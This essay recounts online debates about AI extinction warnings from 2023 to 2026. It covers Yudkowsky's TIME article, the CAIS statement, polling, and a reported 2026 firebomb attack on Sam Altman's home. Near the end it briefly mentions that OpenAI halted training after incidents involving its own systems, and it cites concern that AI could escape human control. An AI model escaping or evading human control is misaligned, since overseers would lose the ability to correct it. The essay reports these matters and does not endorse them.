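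Jacquesthibs had shared the article but was deeply worried by it. He did not think the call for a shutdown would work, and thought it would "just alienate people". He expected it to make the field less credible to people who sympathised with alignment research but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. He suspected that speeding up alignment research would be a more persuasive cause than a long ban.

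At least one AI developer did take offence. Yudkowsky had written that many researchers expected catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. The user TeddyW said that he and his colleagues rejected the prediction entirely and worked on AI because they expected it to benefit humanity. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," he wrote. Bensinger said he knew of many people in the field who thought AI was likely to kill everyone and worked on it anyway. Linch, another user, had not met anyone working on advanced AI with a p(doom) above 50%, but often talked to people at OpenAI or DeepMind who put it between 0.1% and 10%. Linch saw little moral difference between a 5% and a 50% chance of killing everyone. Linch's comments support Yudkowsky's moral complaint better than his description of what researchers believed.

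A user called lilly doubted that the article would alienate the public, because lilly's friends and relatives had become more worried about AI in recent months. Lilly also thought the reaction on Twitter had been acceptable so far. Jacquesthibs replied with links to 19 critical tweets, but lilly still thought the critics were a minority. Lilly then sent the article to four friends who were not effective altruists, did not work on AI and did not live in the San Francisco Bay Area. The comment reporting their reactions became the thread's highest-scoring, at 124 points.

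All four favoured more safeguards or slower development. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but took the experts' concern seriously. Another called the article overwrought and compared its argument to Descartes' attempt to prove God's existence by reasoning alone. The third found the argument hard to dispute and felt that disagreeing with Yudkowsky would be like an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist. The fourth thought the tone was a little over the top and remained optimistic about AI.

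Aaron Gertler praised lilly for consulting people outside the usual online debate, which was better than guessing. But four friends of one Forum user are a tiny and unusual sample, as lilly partly acknowledged, and they may have held similar views before reading the article. Two of them disliked the tone. The summaries lilly gave also include no opinion on the air strikes, which had caused most of the controversy. The friends' reactions suggest that thoughtful outsiders could accept a frightening message about AI, but they are very little evidence of whether the call for military force helped or hurt.

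Nick Laing did not believe that extreme arguments generally turn people against a cause. He wrote that the little evidence available suggested they might bring it more attention and increase support for moderate groups, although he cited no particular study. He also thought AI risk was still obscure enough for almost any publicity to help, but expected this to change within months or years. Brian Tomasik saw a choice between staying friendly with AI companies and getting governments to slow them down, even if that angered developers. He thought public alarm was the most plausible route to a slowdown, but that if nothing very bad happened for a few years, people might decide the "doomsayers" had overreacted and ignore the next warning.

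ThomasW thought a single communication strategy was unlikely, and he did not want "message discipline". He thought so many people were now talking about the risks that one article could no longer damage everyone's credibility. Two months later the lab chiefs supported the extinction statement, which fits his view better than the fear that Yudkowsky would make people avoid the subject.

Jacquesthibs's own mood had changed much sooner. About 27 hours after his first comment, he wrote that things had "blown up" and that he was beginning to see a path to far more investment in alignment. He gave the example of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter, though this was weak evidence of future funding.

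### The warning about violence

In the thread, Wil Perkins predicted that pushing such an extreme account of AI risk would lead to terrorist attacks on chip clusters or on people involved in AI. He thought this would discredit AI safety and perhaps effective altruism as a whole, and might prompt governments to reserve AI for themselves. He also falsely accused Yudkowsky of calling for "literal nuclear strikes".

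Eth thought Perkins was overconfident. He accepted that talk of extinction probably put people working on AI in somewhat more danger, but he did not want that worry to stop serious discussion of public policy. He argued that left-wing criticism of the rich might also make rich people somewhat less safe, and that few would consider that a good reason to silence the left. In his note of 30 March, Yudkowsky warned that critics who described a call for law and treaty as a call for violence might themselves encourage terrorism.

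Three years later, on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to a gate at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Authorities allege that he had travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents. Local News Matters reported that, according to federal authorities, he also carried a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors.

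*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were investigating whether the suspect had help. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026), so a verdict was still far off.

If the allegations are true, Perkins was right that fear of extinction could contribute to violence. That would not make Yudkowsky's article the cause, because by 2026 many people had warned of extinction, including Altman when he signed the 2023 statement. The attack is consistent with Eth's milder view that such warnings would somewhat increase the danger to people in the industry. Perkins's fear that violence would discredit the whole cause looks exaggerated so far, since Altman was proposing limits on AI less than eight months after the attack.

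On 13 April 2026, three days after the attack, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that private violence cannot stop superhuman AI. If one researcher or company disappeared, he says, others would take over the work, and even a ban would delay superhuman AI only slightly unless it covered the whole world. He adds that movements committed to nonviolence succeed more often, and that movements lose public sympathy when they abandon their morals. He compares such violence to a parent killing puppies because their child has cancer, which would not help however certain the diagnosis was.

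This is a good answer to critics who say anyone with a high p(doom) should favour terrorism. It is less reassuring as a protection against violence, because it works only if a desperate person stops to consider whether an attack would achieve anything.

Yudkowsky also writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that he mentioned air strikes to make clear that the treaty would need real enforcement, and because he expected critics to invent something worse if he left the details out. TIME had given him one day to write the article, but he thought he had worded that part carefully. He complains that opponents have since misquoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters", as if he had endorsed a private attacker with a truck bomb.

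He now distinguishes lawful from unlawful force mainly by predictability. Lawful force comes from a few known authorities, and people can avoid it by learning and following their rules, as they avoid prison by paying taxes. His example is North Korea, which he says is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should warn that the site will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but would accept that risk.

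This only partly answers Kalish. A clear warning would help North Korea avoid a strike, but a protection racket can issue clear warnings too. Yudkowsky's definition also requires the force to come from a recognised authority, and Kalish asked who could grant that recognition between countries. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky had imagined Britain, the United States and China acting together against a Russian data centre because they believed it might kill their own people. That belief would explain why they might attack, but it would give Russia no reason to accept their authority.

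## Why was the extinction statement welcomed, and what did users expect from public attention?

By 30 May, Forum users had spent two months arguing about whether a pause would work and whether governments should bomb data centres to enforce one. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement didn't address either question, and many of the comments under it were just congratulations. One user praised the "brilliant coalition-building" and thought it had probably made the world much safer.

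### What users liked, and what they missed

One user, who had signed the pause letter and still thought it had helped, preferred the extinction statement in some respects. Its organisers had concentrated on public figures, so they could check signatures quickly and readers did not have to look through thousands of unfamiliar names. Its single, simple claim also made it easier to build a broad coalition and keep the debate on topic. The user was especially pleased that the signatories included people who had said little about AI risk before, such as the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister.

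The longest disagreement was about the statement's omission of climate change. One user was surprised that it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but left out the one major risk the user thought the world was handling well. This user would not find it very reassuring if AI got only as much attention as pandemics did. Others thought the omission was wise. One argued that AI was more like nuclear war, because fewer actors were involved and disaster might come suddenly. Another expected a comparison with climate change to annoy both the American left, which would think the signatories didn't care enough about the climate, and the right, which would take it as a sign that AI risk was equally fake. The first user saw the tactical point but found it strange to treat nuclear war and pandemics as second-order risks.

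A later survey suggests that leaving climate change out of the statement did not stop people from thinking about it. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) found that the most common reason Americans gave for rejecting the statement, mentioned by 36% of those who did, was that other priorities were more important. Climate change came up particularly often. But these people might have objected even more if the statement had ranked AI beside climate change.

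Users also wondered why Elon Musk had not signed. They guessed that the organisers had failed to reach him, that he had been too busy, or that nobody had asked him because he was controversial. One user thought his name might have doubled the publicity. Another replied that everyone already knew his views, so his signature would add little. Meta's absence worried people more. One user feared that Yann LeCun, who dismissed the risk, was setting the company's safety policy, but nobody in the thread knew whether he was.

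### Was it an attempt at regulatory capture?

The statement reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A Forum user reported that the most common objection there was regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage. Another user saw the same complaint under a Financial Times article. A third quoted the argument in a Telegraph column that big companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation, but the cost can put a new competitor out of business.

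One reply was that most of the signatories were academics, who had no such business to protect. Another user had made the same point to critics but had since come across a good answer to it, which was that professors could benefit too, because talk of extinction diverts attention from social harms that they contribute to and could do something about. They could sign the statement and carry on as before.

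The academics' signatures are good evidence that the statement was more than a company project, but they aren't evidence of what the companies wanted. A professor may sign out of fear and a chief executive in the hope of rules that rivals can't afford. The charge against the professors is weaker, since one could make it against almost anyone who warns about the future, and it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

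Outside the Forum, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. For anyone who agrees, the signatures of three heads of AI labs are a reason to worry about concentrated power as well as about AI itself.

The statement itself proposed no rules, so it contained none that the labs could turn to their advantage. The following week, the *AI Safety Newsletter*, published by the statement's organisers at the Center for AI Safety, supported several proposals from AI ethics researchers, including making developers legally liable for harm their systems cause. Supporting liability would be an odd choice for a group acting on the labs' behalf, although large companies can survive lawsuits more easily than small ones.

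### How much had the signatories agreed on?

The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The short wording attracted some signatories who disagreed even about what it meant. Schneier (2023), a well-known security expert, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI threatened humanity with extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was about as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious but no cause for panic. The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he decided that he should learn not to sign group statements.

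The computer scientist Nello Cristianini complained about the same vagueness in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk," we need to clarify how it could happen*. He wrote that the signatories had described no concrete scenario and left readers with a general sense of alarm and nothing to do about it. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, a user commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* asked whether it was "nuts" that people had to celebrate "a statement this obvious".

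The lack of a policy demand probably mattered most to the lab chiefs. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss extinction as a fringe worry, but they were not evidence that the labs would accept any particular limit.

### From the White House to a moral backlash

The new attention had reached Washington the day after the letter and the TIME article appeared. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter who asked about AI at the White House briefing as Peter Doocy. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre mentioned a set of principles from the previous October and a "comprehensive process" that was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked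 if she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others laughed. When he asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?", she referred to the process again.

After the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety told Forum readers that Jean-Pierre had laughed at the idea of extinction, and that the White House had rapidly changed its attitude. It cited as evidence a new national research plan that called for work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. But according to the transcript, Jean-Pierre laughed while remarking on Doocy's delivery, and soon afterwards said the administration was taking the matter "very seriously". The White House had also published the research plan a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have prompted it. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, did respond directly to the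 statement, writing that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully".

In early May, Greg Colbourn wrote on the Forum that there might be only months left to bring AI under control. He called for a global ban on training models larger than GPT-4, and wanted more than 100 million people to demand it publicly. He urged readers to drop everything else and to avoid hedging when they spoke in public. He had cried when he read Yudkowsky's article, because it finally seemed acceptable to say such things aloud. Covid gave him hope because it had shown how quickly public opinion could change, and he expected a mass movement to eclipse effective altruism soon.

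When Colbourn posted the same text on LessWrong, one user downvoted it for encouraging "flailing", meaning well-intentioned but harmful panicked action. The user said people might spread bad arguments or turn AI into a partisan issue, and also mentioned the unilateralist's curse: if many people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to go ahead, even if everyone else has good reasons to hold back. Colbourn answered that industry self-regulation had already failed, and that no activist could do as much damage as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic had done.

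Another critic looked up two papers that Colbourn had cited as signs of reckless progress. In one, researchers used GPT-4 to search for better neural network designs, but only on very small sets of images. In the other, researchers combined GPT-4 with planning software to solve puzzles such as rearranging blocks on a table. The critic saw no route from either to an AI that could take over the world. Colbourn said he was worried about what would happen when people scaled the work up.

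The post had 13 points after 24 votes, and Colbourn complained that LessWrong users rewarded essays about doom but not attempts to prevent it. Somebody suggested that many voters wanted action and disliked only his tone or his particular proposals. His critics were right about the timing, because the runaway process he thought could begin within months has still not begun three and a half years later. But they gave no example of a campaign like his doing the harm they feared.

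On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, Geoffrey Miller predicted that the public would do much to slow AI development without a moratorium. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to cause moral outrage. He predicted that researchers would then leave the field as their work became stigmatized, investors would avoid it, and suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Miller thought this stigma could delay AGI more than strict regulation, and that an international ban would probably be impossible without it. He insisted that he meant a non-violent movement, and took no position on whether it would be good.

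Miller expected the backlash within twenty years, so it is too early to call him wrong. Recent polls show that Americans have become wary of AI, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres have become a prominent issue in major political races. But companies have still found the staff, money and chips to build models as advanced as GPT-6. So far the hostility is far below the level that Miller thought would choke off research.

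### What did the public think?

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023), a polling company, asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and 40% were not very or not at all concerned. In the same survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it.

One Forum user wrote "It's happening!!" and another joked that there was still time to polarise the issue. Others warned against reading too much into the survey results, because people will answer questions about subjects they have hardly considered, and such answers rarely affect how they vote. The word "concerned" was also ambiguous, since it could mean that respondents thought extinction was likely or just that it would be very bad. The question about the pause mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders who wanted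 one but nobody who disagreed.

YouGov addressed some of these criticisms in a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. The share concerned about extinction from AI was again 46%, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons. The pollsters randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question about a pause. Support was 57% when the question did not mention the letter, 61% with the original wording and 60% when it included arguments from both sides.

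This was the closest anyone came to an experiment on whether the letter persuaded people. But with about 330 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a seven-point gap, so the four-point difference is little evidence of an effect. Some of those who did not see the letter mentioned had probably heard about it in the news.

Later in April, Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to effective altruism, polled 2,444 US adults. It told them that some technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed. With this wording, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. But 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4% chose it as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

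The think tank tested the extinction statement on 2,407 adults on 2–3 June. Jamie E and Moss (2023) report in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When asked whether they supported it, 58% did and 22% were opposed. Support was only seven points higher than for the pause in April, so the statement's lack of a policy demand seems to have mattered much less to the public than to the lab chiefs. However, Jamie E and Moss warn that people who agree with the statement may not support specific measures.

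Half the respondents put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15% or higher, yet 68% worried at most "a little bit" in daily life. People who took a 15% chance literally would presumably worry more, which suggests that many respondents did not firmly believe their estimates. Worry had hardly changed since April. The pollsters estimated a 52% chance that a random person in June would be more worried than a random person in April, where 50% would mean no difference.

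By 2026 most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The share was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) puts it at 64%, based on interviews with 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Only 8% said development was too slow, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The joke about polarisation has partly come true, since 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's first poll had found no clear difference between the parties on extinction.

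None of these polls can isolate the effect of the letter, the TIME article or the statement. YouGov's first survey came five days after the letter and less than three weeks after the release of GPT-4, and there was no earlier survey with the same questions for comparison. Between Rethink Priorities' two polls, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, which also drew heavy press coverage. A person can also think AI is moving too fast without fearing extinction. Ortutay and Sanders, for example, spoke to a Minnesota truck driver who mainly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job.

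### Would the warnings look foolish by 2028?

In early June 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote on the Forum that the publicity might have been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. But many members of the public were getting the impression that it was close, and politicians were staking their reputations on the issue.

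He asked readers to imagine the year 2028 if he was right about the timing. AI would have brought benefits and some harms, perhaps worse than those of 2023 but nowhere near catastrophic. People would remember that experts had predicted extinction, and this would seem "a bit silly". But the danger would still be real, and might only then be entering its most acute period. Leaders would need to act together just when the earlier false alarm had made them hardest to convince. Brian Tomasik had raised this problem of crying wolf more briefly in the TIME thread.

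Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted campaigners to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it was quite likely more than a decade away. He accepted that it might come sooner and that preparing for it could take decades anyway, and he did not call the campaign a mistake. He also advised campaigners not to celebrate winning a debate they might lose again within five years, and to work with AI ethics researchers, who would probably appear to have been right.

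The first reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the most dangerous systems were thirty years away. By 2033 its importance would be more obvious, so few people would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another user considered it overwhelmingly likely, because existing AI would change education, work and private lives even if research stalled.

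A third user thought impressive AI would have the opposite effect. People would enjoy the benefits, see no large-scale disaster and conclude that the "doomers" had held back something wonderful. Companies would train their models to behave well enough that only people who thought deeply about the risk would remain worried. The second user replied that as AI spread, it would also be involved in more harmful events, such as a recent suicide that a chatbot had apparently encouraged. These events would keep people talking about the subject.

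Concern did fade for a while. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question about extinction in November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 this had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Kevin Roose, who had covered the extinction statement for the New York Times, said people were starting to discount such predictions because AI systems "keep not ending the world". The fall fits his description, but people may also simply have heard less about extinction since the spring of 2023.

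At the end of 2026, events support the users who expected AI progress to keep the worry respectable. The heads of leading labs are calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI has twice stopped training after incidents involving its own systems. Ortutay and Sanders describe the risk that AI could escape human control as an increasingly pressing concern that was once "the stuff of science fiction". President Trump opposes slowing down, but his stated reason is competition with China, not that the warnings of 2023 were a false alarm.

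Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario could still come true. He estimated that the most dangerous systems would not arrive until after the middle of 2033, which leaves more than six years in which AI could keep improving without a catastrophe and people could get used to it.
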